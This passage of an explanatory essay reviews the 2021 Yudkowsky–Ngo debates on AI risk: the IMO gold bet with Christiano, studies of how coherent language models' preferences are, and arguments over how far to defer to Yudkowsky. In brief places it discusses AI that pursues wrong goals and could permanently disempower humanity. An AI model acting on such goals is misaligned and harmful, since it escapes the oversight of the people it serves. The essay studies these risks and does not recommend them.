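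Yudkowsky didn't think good answers to textbook questions had much to do with science. He thought GPT-3 could be superhuman at remixing sentences about economics, and that this would matter about as much as a calculator's perfect arithmetic. Ngo proposed a harder case, a future model that could hold its own in a debate with an economics professor. Yudkowsky asked whether its points would be new. Ngo thought novelty was very hard to verify, and too high a bar, since most professors may never have made a new good argument either. Yudkowsky said that if the points weren't new, a model could debate that well without being able to do science. He also rejected published papers as a test, because he distrusted peer review and recalled that a computer program had already got nonsense past it. Nearly everyone at the 10th percentile would also fail the test he suggested himself, inventing a handaxe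 without having seen one.

Yudkowsky would let GPT-3 pass every test they could run, and Ngo thought the tests that Yudkowsky considered meaningful were all impractical. Ngo said that Yudkowsky's position was not unreasonable but made opposing predictions hard to find.

Progress in mathematics has since removed one of the obstacles. AI now meets the standard of novelty that Yudkowsky applied to the economics debate, because nobody had a proof of the Riemann hypothesis to copy. Software can also check whether a proof is correct. Yudkowsky can still argue that mathematics is shallower than science. He had been pretty sure that GPT-4 would not produce reasonable, correct science papers, and thought the same would "largely" be true of GPT-5, though he could not absolutely rule out that people would manage it by shallow methods within five years. If an AI did produce such papers, he thought, it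 had probably learned something deep, and its developers had trained it "beyond the point of safe shallowness". On this view, an AI that does good science should be close to dangerous. Ngo could have held him to that prediction if they had agreed in advance on what counts as good science and as danger.

### The Olympiad bet

Yudkowsky did make one bet with stated probabilities, against Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who expects AI to progress more smoothly than Yudkowsky does. It concerned the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest for secondary-school students. Christiano (2022) recorded the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave less than an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would be able to win gold under contest conditions in any year from 2022 to 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. Christiano clarified in *Will an AI get gold on any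 International Math Olympiad*, a prediction market on the bet, that he first said under 4% and raised his estimate after looking at past problems and medal thresholds.

The stake was "epistemic credit", measured in bits, with each bit doubling the odds in favour of one forecaster. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain log₂(0.16 / 0.08) = 1 bit. If none did, Christiano would gain log₂(0.92 / 0.84), or about an eighth of a bit. Christiano stood to gain less because both men thought gold unlikely, so its absence would have been only weak evidence for his forecast over Yudkowsky's.

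In July 2025 both Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal level at the Olympiad. Only Google had officially entered, and the Olympiad certified its results (Axios, *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete*, 2025). Both systems scored 35 out of 42, solving the first five problems and failing the sixth (Willison, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, 2025). A commenter on the bet reports that the market resolved in Yudkowsky's favour and that Christiano confirmed it. Christiano had also given under 4% to an AI solving the hardest problem, which under the rules would normally be the sixth. He was right about this, but neither man won on it because Yudkowsky had offered no competing number.

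The bet tested how fast AI would improve at mathematics, and Yudkowsky was less wrong about this than Christiano and many specialists. Alexander Wei, who announced OpenAI's result, recalled in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* that in 2021 he had forecast that AI would score 30% on MATH by July 2025, and had thought everyone else too optimistic. The problems in MATH are much easier than the IMO's. One contest is a noisy measure even of speed. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* argued that the 2025 paper had five easy-to-medium problems and one "brutal" one, so gold showed better reliability but no clearly new ability.

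The bet on Olympiad gold did not test expected utility theory. Coherence doesn't imply a date for an Olympiad medal, and someone who thinks AIs are bundles of habits could also have bet on gold. Christiano said in advance that the bet mostly tested his intuition about a field he had never worked in and had little bearing on deep facts about intelligence, partly because he and Yudkowsky were optimistic about similar methods. He did expect that losing would raise his probability of a "hard takeoff", a sudden and rapid rise in AI capability, from 30% to perhaps 50%.

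Yudkowsky and Christiano had also looked for events that Yudkowsky thought very unlikely, so that he could risk more. Yudkowsky named three that seemed likelier on Christiano's view than on his own: ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year, the world economy doubling within four years, and somebody spending $10 trillion to train one AI. None has happened, but Christiano didn't expect the first, and expected the third only after the danger had arrived. He pointed out that Yudkowsky would find it hard to collect on the second, because the bet would stay open until the end of the world was close.

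### Do language models have coherent preferences?

Yudkowsky predicted on 14 September that trained networks will come to weigh outcomes and probabilities, which follows much more directly from the theory. No AI in 2021 was capable enough to test this on. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) has since tested parts of it on 23 language models.

They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and repeatedly asked each model which of two it preferred. They then fitted a utility to each outcome, treating it as a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The fitted probability that a model prefers x to y is

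P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

where Φ converts a distance in standard deviations into a probability. If the means differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. The better this fits a model's choices, the more nearly a single ranking explains them.

Larger models' preferences fitted a utility function better. Preference cycles, the basis of the money pump, occur when a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. They fell below 1% of sampled triples in the largest models. Random choices would produce cycles in 25% of triples, since two of the eight ways to settle three comparisons are circular. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the probability-weighted average utility of its possible results, even when they had to estimate the probabilities themselves. In 20 small scenarios where one state might lead to another, larger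 models tended to value the first state according to where it was likely to lead. This effect disappeared when Mazeika and colleagues made the probabilities unrealistic. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, and the largest models named the option with their highest fitted utility just over 60% of the time.

This is the best support any of Yudkowsky's 2021 predictions has received, and he made that prediction more than three years beforehand. But much of it has a simpler explanation. Language models learn from human writing, in which people mostly prefer health to illness and more money to less, and larger models imitate these preferences more consistently. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that larger models' utilities resemble one another because the models share training data. Yudkowsky argued that pressure to solve hard problems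 creates coherence. Separating the two explanations would require comparing the same model before and after it is trained to solve hard problems.

The method is also somewhat biased towards finding coherence. The models had to answer "A" or "B", with no option to express indifference. The experimenters asked each question in both orders and pooled the answers, so a model that always answers "A" is counted as indifferent between the two options even though it is inconsistent.

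One finding points the other way. When Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between $1,000 now and a different sum later, larger models increasingly discounted the future hyperbolically, as humans do. Suppose an agent discounts this way by dividing any sum by 1 plus 0.1 for each month of delay. It prefers $1,000 now to $1,500 in six months, which it values at $937.50. But it prefers $1,500 in 30 months to $1,000 in 24 months, because it values them at $375 and $294. Two years later it will want to switch to the $1,000, and a trader can charge it for the switch. Impatience is compatible with expected utility theory, but an agent that predictably reverses its plans is a standard target for a money pump.

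Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked how consistently AIs fail. They put the same questions to a model at least 30 times each and split its error into two parts, bias (the error of its average answer) and variance (how much its answers scatter):

error = bias² + variance

Their measure, error-incoherence, is the share of a model's error that comes from variance. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time scores 0, and one whose errors show no consistent bias scores 1. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, coding tasks and questions about AI safety.

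The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more incoherent their errors were. Even among answers to the same question, the longer half varied more but were about as accurate as the shorter half. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent on easy questions and less coherent on the hardest, though the result for the hardest questions was very noisy. Averaging several answers reduced the variation, as expected, but Hägele and colleagues noted that an AI acting in the world often can't undo a step and try again. They also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks grew, their bias fell much faster than their variance, so they learned the right goal sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably. Hägele and colleagues concluded that future AI failures will look more like industrial accidents than like the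 steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

If so, this counts against Yudkowsky's picture, but the measure is a weak test of it. Incoherence is the share of total error that comes from variance, so it can rise while a model gets better at everything. A model with a squared bias of 9 and a variance of 1 has a total error of 10 and an incoherence of 10%. If the squared bias falls to 1, the total error falls to 2, but incoherence rises to 50%. Inconsistent answers also don't imply that a model lacks a goal. A student who badly wants to pass an exam and guesses at the hard questions will give different answers on different days. Hägele and colleagues also said that their tasks had well-specified targets, and worried that bias would come to dominate where developers reward the wrong thing, which is the case that worries Yudkowsky most.

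The two papers can both be right, since a model may rank outcomes consistently and still make erratic mistakes. Neither measures what Yudkowsky meant by planning. Choosing which painting to save is choosing an outcome, and in the small scenarios models rated how much they liked a state, not how to reach it. A direct test would give an AI a limited budget, several conflicting plans and an unfamiliar problem, then check whether it divides the budget consistently with a single set of utilities and probabilities, and whether it still does so when someone interferes. It would also use stronger models, because Yudkowsky's prediction was about AIs that already solve lots of novel problems, and the models in both papers came well before any that could help prove the Riemann hypothesis.

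Ngo had predicted only that early AGIs might be as imperfectly coherent as humans. The models tested almost never have circular preferences, but they choose their favourite outcome only 60% of the time and discount future money much as people do. These results fit Ngo's prediction about as well as they fit Yudkowsky's claim, which he qualified with "roughly".

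## Reasons outsiders cannot inspect, and how far to defer to them

The 2021 forecasts leave most of the dispute open, so someone deciding how worried to be has to judge either Yudkowsky's reasons or Yudkowsky himself. His reasons are hard to judge because he didn't share some of them, partly because he couldn't convey them and partly because he thought sharing them would be dangerous. Judging Yudkowsky himself means deciding how far to defer to him, that is, how much weight to give his views because they are his, without having checked the reasons. Ngo had complained that the reasons were hidden, but in 2022 he defended giving Yudkowsky's views a good deal of weight.

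### What Yudkowsky could not convey

Yudkowsky didn't know how to prescribe the homework exercises, but he guessed at one when he and Ngo discussed what a person's utility function assigns its numbers to. A student would take an agent, perhaps a human, whose choices supposedly can't fit expected utility theory, and work out how to pump money from it or offer it money it would turn down. The student would repeat this a few dozen times. Yudkowsky added that if somebody told him an exercise like this would change his mind, he would change it immediately to save time. He thought many other people lacked this habit.

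Anybody can try the exercise, and it would probably make them quicker at spotting inconsistent choices. But Ngo doubted that training removes such inconsistencies from an AI, and the exercise wouldn't show that it does. Skipping the exercise only makes sense for someone who already trusts Yudkowsky about how it will turn out.

Yudkowsky also thought that people lacked the relevant experience. He mainly meant effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, many of whom work on AI risk. He thought the typical one had never worked with a really deep generalisation. He said that much of his own knowledge came from such work, before he tried to argue for any of it, and that trying to convey the real source "feels doomed". He tried simpler language, talking about "navigating a path through time" instead of expected utility, but this lost some of the technical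 content, and people still assumed he meant conscious planning.

Yudkowsky isn't the only person who reports having the skill he described. John Wentworth recognised it and was more willing to suggest exercises. He told readers to take some physics and economics classes, then look for uses of the ideas that don't resemble any they have seen before. But people who share an intuition can also share a mistake, and Ngo couldn't tell whether that had happened here. He told Yudkowsky that he understood consequentialism well enough to invent an analogy about as good as Soares's laser, but still didn't know why Yudkowsky found the idea more compelling than he did. Yudkowsky might have understood the details better, or he might have had different intuitions about how far to trust abstractions. On the discussion page that MIRI opened at the end of the series, a reader discussed Ngo's verdict that Yudkowsky's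 core intuitions about intelligence were not too implausible, but not compelling enough either.

Another reader argued that if it is obvious to you that you aren't a crackpot, you should trust your intuitions and carry on. Ngo agreed that Yudkowsky should trust his. But he was asking what outside observers should believe when they don't have time to absorb and evaluate those intuitions, and he denied that asking for evidence that the intuitions track reality was a demand for modesty. Ngo seems right about this. A chess master may be justified in sacrificing a queen on instinct, but a spectator who can't follow the position would want to know the master's rating before betting on the move. Yudkowsky and a sensible observer could therefore disagree widely without either having reasoned badly.

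### What Yudkowsky would not say

A different obstacle came up when Ngo and Yudkowsky disagreed about what separates humans from chimpanzees. Yudkowsky treats the gap as evidence that a fairly small change in a mind's design can produce an enormous jump in ability, which AI might repeat. Ngo mentioned that human brains are three or four times as large, but mainly credited culture and the small adaptations for learning it, such as infants' interest in language and mimicry. He thought chimpanzees had reasonably general intelligence but had not evolved to apply it to technology, because they had no accumulating culture in which technological skill would have been useful.

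Ngo predicted from this that chimpanzees with the human adaptations for cultural learning, raised in a human culture, could do a range of jobs, mostly manual ones. He expected a species with only a chimpanzee's general intelligence, but as well adapted to abstract reasoning as chimpanzees are to physical survival, to be superhuman at scientific research. Nobody can run either experiment at present. Ngo also thought that a human-level AI trained only to answer questions would find acting in the world about as hard as chimpanzees find doing science. Beth Barnes, another alignment researcher, objected that predicting the world and influencing it seem to have much more in common than chimpanzee social life and science do. Ngo's account is speculative, but it was clear enough for Barnes to dispute a specific step.

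Ngo said he knew of no compelling alternative from Yudkowsky, and supposed that Yudkowsky was just extrapolating from the size of the gap. Yudkowsky replied that he never sounded confident about anything unless he thought he had a more detailed picture than the other person. But he said that to win this argument he would have to correctly list the abilities that an AGI needs and that systems like GPT-3 can't reach, and he thought publishing such a list would leave the world worse off. Ngo apologised for his inference and asked how they could proceed.

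When Ngo and Yudkowsky talked again on 4 October, Yudkowsky described a dilemma: if a theory of how to build AGI is true, stating it does harm, and if it is false, no argument based on it is sound. He suggested getting around this by showing that learning any of the details would shift people's views in a predictable direction. His example was estimating how much computation an AGI will need from how much the human brain uses. People know in detail how bodies and computers consume energy, so nobody would estimate one's energy use from the other's. Yudkowsky expected that anyone who knew how the first AGI used computation would find the comparison with brains equally unconvincing.

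Ngo answered that looking at the details had made him less convinced. He used to find it fairly compelling that AI would take off suddenly because humans had. Then he looked at how humans had done it and arrived at his cultural explanation, which doesn't carry over to AI. Yudkowsky pointed out that AIs have advantages of their own, since developers can run more and more of an AI but can't enlarge a brain. Ngo said this argument had also looked weaker on inspection, because in 2021 it was hard to improve a trained network by giving it more computation while it was running. Yudkowsky admitted that he didn't know how to apply his general argument about details to the point Ngo cared about.

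Yudkowsky replied that if an architecture has trouble using more computation, researchers are likely to invent a better one, plausibly before AI becomes generally intelligent. This prediction has held up well. Since 2024, developers have trained language models to reason at length before they answer, and the models do better when they use more computation, although the improvement came mainly from new training methods rather than a new architecture. Anyone could follow Yudkowsky's argument for this prediction, and he didn't need the withheld theory to make it.

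Secrecy about how to build AGI can be sensible, and Ngo, who had just joined OpenAI, was an awkward person to confide in. But an outsider learns very little from hearing that a secret theory exists, because someone with a mistaken theory would also refuse to publish it. Yudkowsky could have left a sealed, dated account with someone he trusted, to be opened once it could no longer do harm. That would not have helped Ngo in 2021, but it would have let people test the theory eventually.

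Arguments stated openly had more effect on both men. Ngo ended his 25 September statement by saying that he now thought AI risk was higher than he had before, even though he had found the arguments about consequentialism less convincing than he expected. He had become less hopeful about governments after comparing the effort various AI controls would require with past efforts such as Project Apollo. Yudkowsky commented that stopping other countries from leading in AI would be far harder than Ngo supposed. He then softened his estimate when Carl Shulman, another participant, pointed out that the world's advanced chips depend on a single maker of lithography machines.

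### Garfinkel's case against special deference

By the spring of 2022, Yudkowsky was publicly describing human extinction from AI as almost certain. That June, Ben Garfinkel's *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022) argued that people should not defer to Yudkowsky about the level of risk more than to any other smart person who has thought about the subject for a long time. Garfinkel put the risk of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century at a low-to-mid single-digit percentage. He worried that newcomers were adopting Yudkowsky's probability of doom, and that this would distort their priorities and make them needlessly anxious. He acknowledged that Yudkowsky doesn't ask anyone to defer to him.

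Garfinkel gave six examples. In an essay he last updated in 1999, at about age 20, Yudkowsky guessed that transformative nanotechnology would arrive by 2010, and he expected it to wipe out humanity unless superintelligence came first. In 2001 he apparently believed that his own small team would build an AI that surpassed humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. In the 2008 debate with Hanson, he imagined a few programmers in a basement writing an AI that could rewrite itself and soon take over the world, with very little computing power. Garfinkel adds that Yudkowsky thought economic output could plausibly rise by twenty orders of magnitude in little more than a week. This is somewhat unfair, because in the passage Garfinkel quotes, Yudkowsky answers that the figure "doesn't sound right" except at the very end of the process.

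The other three examples are that Yudkowsky treated the early arguments for AI risk as close to decisive, that he relied heavily on coherence arguments in the mid-2010s, and that he has never publicly acknowledged how mixed his record is. The forecasts about nanotechnology and his own team were clearly wrong. But his confidence in the early arguments and his reliance on coherence arguments were mistakes only if those arguments were weak, and people who can judge that have much less need to defer to anyone.

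One of Garfinkel's quotations is also relevant to the withheld theory of AGI. In 2005 Yudkowsky wrote that his theory of AI at the time was "considerably deeper" than the one he had put online, and he thought it might allow a very small team to succeed. His institute never built an AGI, but it also stopped trying, so nobody fully tested the theory. Still, he had been confident in an unpublished theory of AI before, and nothing visible came of it.

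After a long discussion in the comments, Garfinkel listed what he would change in his post. He had said from the start that his examples were cherry-picked, but he now said he should have explained how he picked them. He had read old papers and mailing lists, formed the impression that a dramatic and confident prediction had guided each stage of Yudkowsky's career, and written down the cases that came to mind. He could not show that they were representative. He also conceded that the post didn't do enough to support its main claim, because it never weighed the bad forecasts against Yudkowsky's long study of AI risk and his part in developing the arguments for it. Commenters had shown him a more favourable reading of the coherence arguments, and he thought he might drop that example.

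He still believed that the record showed a substantial bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions. He also denied that the first person to take an idea seriously is necessarily the best judge of whether it is true. That person may be attached to the idea, or may have accepted it early because they are too easily convinced.

In 2023 another critic tried to check Yudkowsky's claims in fields with established experts, and argued that he had been confidently wrong about questions such as consciousness. This is a sensible way to test someone whose reasons you can't inspect. But philosophers disagree with one another about consciousness, so an error there is much harder to establish than an error in a prediction that nanotechnology would arrive by 2010.

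### Ngo's defence and Shah's reply

Ngo downvoted Garfinkel's post. He thought its advice to give Yudkowsky no special weight was plainly wrong, because Yudkowsky had been one of the best few thinkers in the world on a very difficult subject. Most other researchers have no list of embarrassing forecasts because they never made big claims, and Ngo called a mixed record "the price of entry" for original work. He accepted that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident and said people should correct for this, but still defer more to the general direction of his views than to almost anyone else's.

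He also distinguished between a person's credence based on their own reasoning and their credence after taking other people's opinions into account. Yudkowsky may report the first kind while more cautious researchers report the second. If so, Garfinkel's method rewards people who say little or repeat the consensus, and penalises those who came up with the ideas behind it.

Ngo cited effective altruists' strong shift towards Yudkowsky's views over the previous decade as evidence in Yudkowsky's favour. This is only good evidence if they shifted because they had examined the arguments. Garfinkel suspected that many of them were deferring to Yudkowsky, directly or through other people, and if he was right, the shift partly reflects Yudkowsky's reputation. Garfinkel also replied that an innovative thinker need not have accurate credences, and that by 2022 nearly everyone in the community already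 took AI risk seriously and needed to know whether the risk was nearer 5% or 99%.

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, agreed that a researcher looking for new ideas can mostly ignore Yudkowsky's exact numbers, but thought that people who make decisions can't. Suppose a funder is considering work to prevent a pandemic that would end humanity. That work achieves nothing in the long run if AI kills everyone anyway, so its value is proportional to the chance that AI doesn't. If the funder's credence in doom from AI is 99.99%, the work is worth a ten-thousandth of what it would be worth if AI posed no such risk. If the credence is below 50%, the work loses less than half its value.

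Shah had heard the 99.99% figure second-hand, and one participant guessed that Yudkowsky's real credence was around 95%, because the higher figure assumed there would be no miracles. At 95% the value falls by a factor of 20. This reduction is much smaller than at 99.99%, but it is still ten times the reduction at 50% and enough to change what a funder should do.

Ngo objected that it makes no sense to adopt Yudkowsky's view of how important AI is without also adopting his view of how little extra money can do about it. He then offered a calculation of his own, for an organisation that would help Yudkowsky to work more by dealing with his health problems. Ngo assumed that its value depends mainly on whether a few of Yudkowsky's key claims are true. Suppose Yudkowsky gives them 90% and every other researcher gives them 10%. Someone who ignores Yudkowsky uses 0.1. Someone else halves his 90%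 to correct for overconfidence, gives the result 30% of the weight, and gives the other researchers 70%:

0.3 × 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.135 + 0.07 = 0.205

The organisation now looks about twice as valuable, and Ngo thought a factor of two was small compared with the other uncertainties in funding AI alignment.

Shah called this a crazy way to estimate cost-effectiveness. If one person is 70% sure that a deworming charity's supporters are right and another is 50% sure, their estimates of the charity's value can still differ by more than a factor of 1.4, because they may also disagree about how much good it does if the supporters are right. Shah is correct about the calculation, which only compares probabilities. If Yudkowsky also thinks success would be worth a thousand times what the others think, his view will dominate the result even if it gets only modest weight. Ngo answered that nobody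 should combine estimates this way.

### Weighing worldviews by their advice

Ngo (2022) proposed the alternative a month later in *Making decisions using multiple worldviews*, which discusses what to do when you can't merge several worldviews into one. A worldview is a connected set of beliefs from which a person's forecasts and advice both follow. Ngo uses the example of applying to MIT to show what goes wrong when you average the credences of different worldviews. One worldview implies that you will probably get in and regret going, and the other implies that you will almost certainly be rejected but would love it there.

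Suppose, for example, that applying takes 1 unit of effort, that the first worldview gives a 90% chance of an outcome worth −2, and that the second gives a 5% chance of an outcome worth 10.

| | Chance of admission | Value of attending | Expected value after the cost of applying |
|---|---|---|---|
| First worldview | 90% | −2 | −2.8 |
| Second worldview | 5% | 10 | −0.5 |
| Average of the two | 47.5% | 4 | +0.9 |

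Both worldviews advise against applying, but their averaged estimates recommend it.

Ngo proposed first working out what you would do if you accepted each worldview, then combining these recommendations. Worldviews whose past advice was useful would get more weight, and each would have its greatest influence on the decisions that are most important according to that worldview. He compared this to a parliament in which delegates spread their votes across policies. Yudkowsky's worldview might then determine how some new alignment researchers spend their first months, but it wouldn't redirect all the money for biosecurity.

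On this approach, a record of predictions matters only as a guide to how good someone's advice is. Overconfidence may do little harm, because someone who is 90% sure of a danger and someone who is 50% sure will often recommend the same work. Ngo would care more about whether predictions were novel and in the right direction than about whether their probabilities were accurate. He admitted that people have much less data on how advice turned out than on predictions, and that the delegates would need to understand one another to bargain well, although the proposal was meant for cases where they don't. Shah thought the weight given to each worldview still mattered a great deal, because cutting a worldview's share from 50% to 30% moves a fifth of all resources.

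Yudkowsky does better on Ngo's test than on Garfinkel's, but his record is still mixed. Ngo thought the main effect of Yudkowsky's past advice was that people started technical alignment research much earlier. Shah agreed that this was probably good, though he knew of machine-learning researchers whom Yudkowsky had put off the subject. But around 2000, Yudkowsky advised building superintelligence as fast as possible, before nanotechnology arrived. By his own later views, this could have killed everyone, which counts against an adviser much more than a badly calibrated forecast does.

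A commenter objected that Ngo's proposal treats each worldview as a unit, when it is more useful to examine the claims inside it. Most worldviews, the commenter argued, contain strong claims about only a few things. Yudkowsky's, for example, may imply little about any particular feature of future AI, except that no combination of features makes alignment easy. You can take that claim on its own and ask when it holds. Ngo pointed out that most alignment researchers believe the opposite, so you would soon have a contradiction. The commenter replied that you should then admit you don't know which claim fails, and keep investigating. Ngo agreed that examining the claims is better when you can do it, but said his proposal was for people who have to act before they have finished.

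In June 2022, Paul Christiano had published a list of his agreements and disagreements with Yudkowsky, which did much of what the commenter wanted. He agreed that AI had a good chance of permanently disempowering humanity, and that the danger could arrive soon and without a consensus that it was coming. But he expected AI to become very useful for alignment research before it became catastrophically dangerous, and thought researchers could learn a lot from failures along the way. Ngo recommended the list over Garfinkel's post and considered the agreements a significant tribute to Yudkowsky's record. The list lets readers see which of Yudkowsky's claims a well-informed critic accepts, so they needn't trust or distrust him wholesale. Readers still have to defer, though, because Christiano stated most of his disagreements without arguing for them.

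Ngo's two positions are mostly consistent. In 2021 he said outsiders had not been given enough reason to share Yudkowsky's confidence. In 2022 he put his credence in Yudkowsky's worldview at perhaps 15 or 20%, which is high enough to make the worldview worth acting on but far below the confidence Yudkowsky expressed. Both times he also valued novel predictions.

Ngo's positions are harder to reconcile on the value of internal consistency. He told Shah that internally consistent worldviews deserve extra weight, partly because they are easier to refute from history when they are wrong. But in 2021 he had warned that people overrate theories that fit the known facts beautifully, and had complained that very little in Yudkowsky's theory could be refuted from history. Shah replied that nearly all experts seem consistent within their own fields, and that plenty of popular science books present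 worldviews that are consistent and wrong. Ngo's better argument is that Yudkowsky identified an important problem long before most people did. That is a good reason to investigate his concerns, but much weaker support for his view that the problem is nearly hopeless, which depends on the theory Ngo could not inspect.
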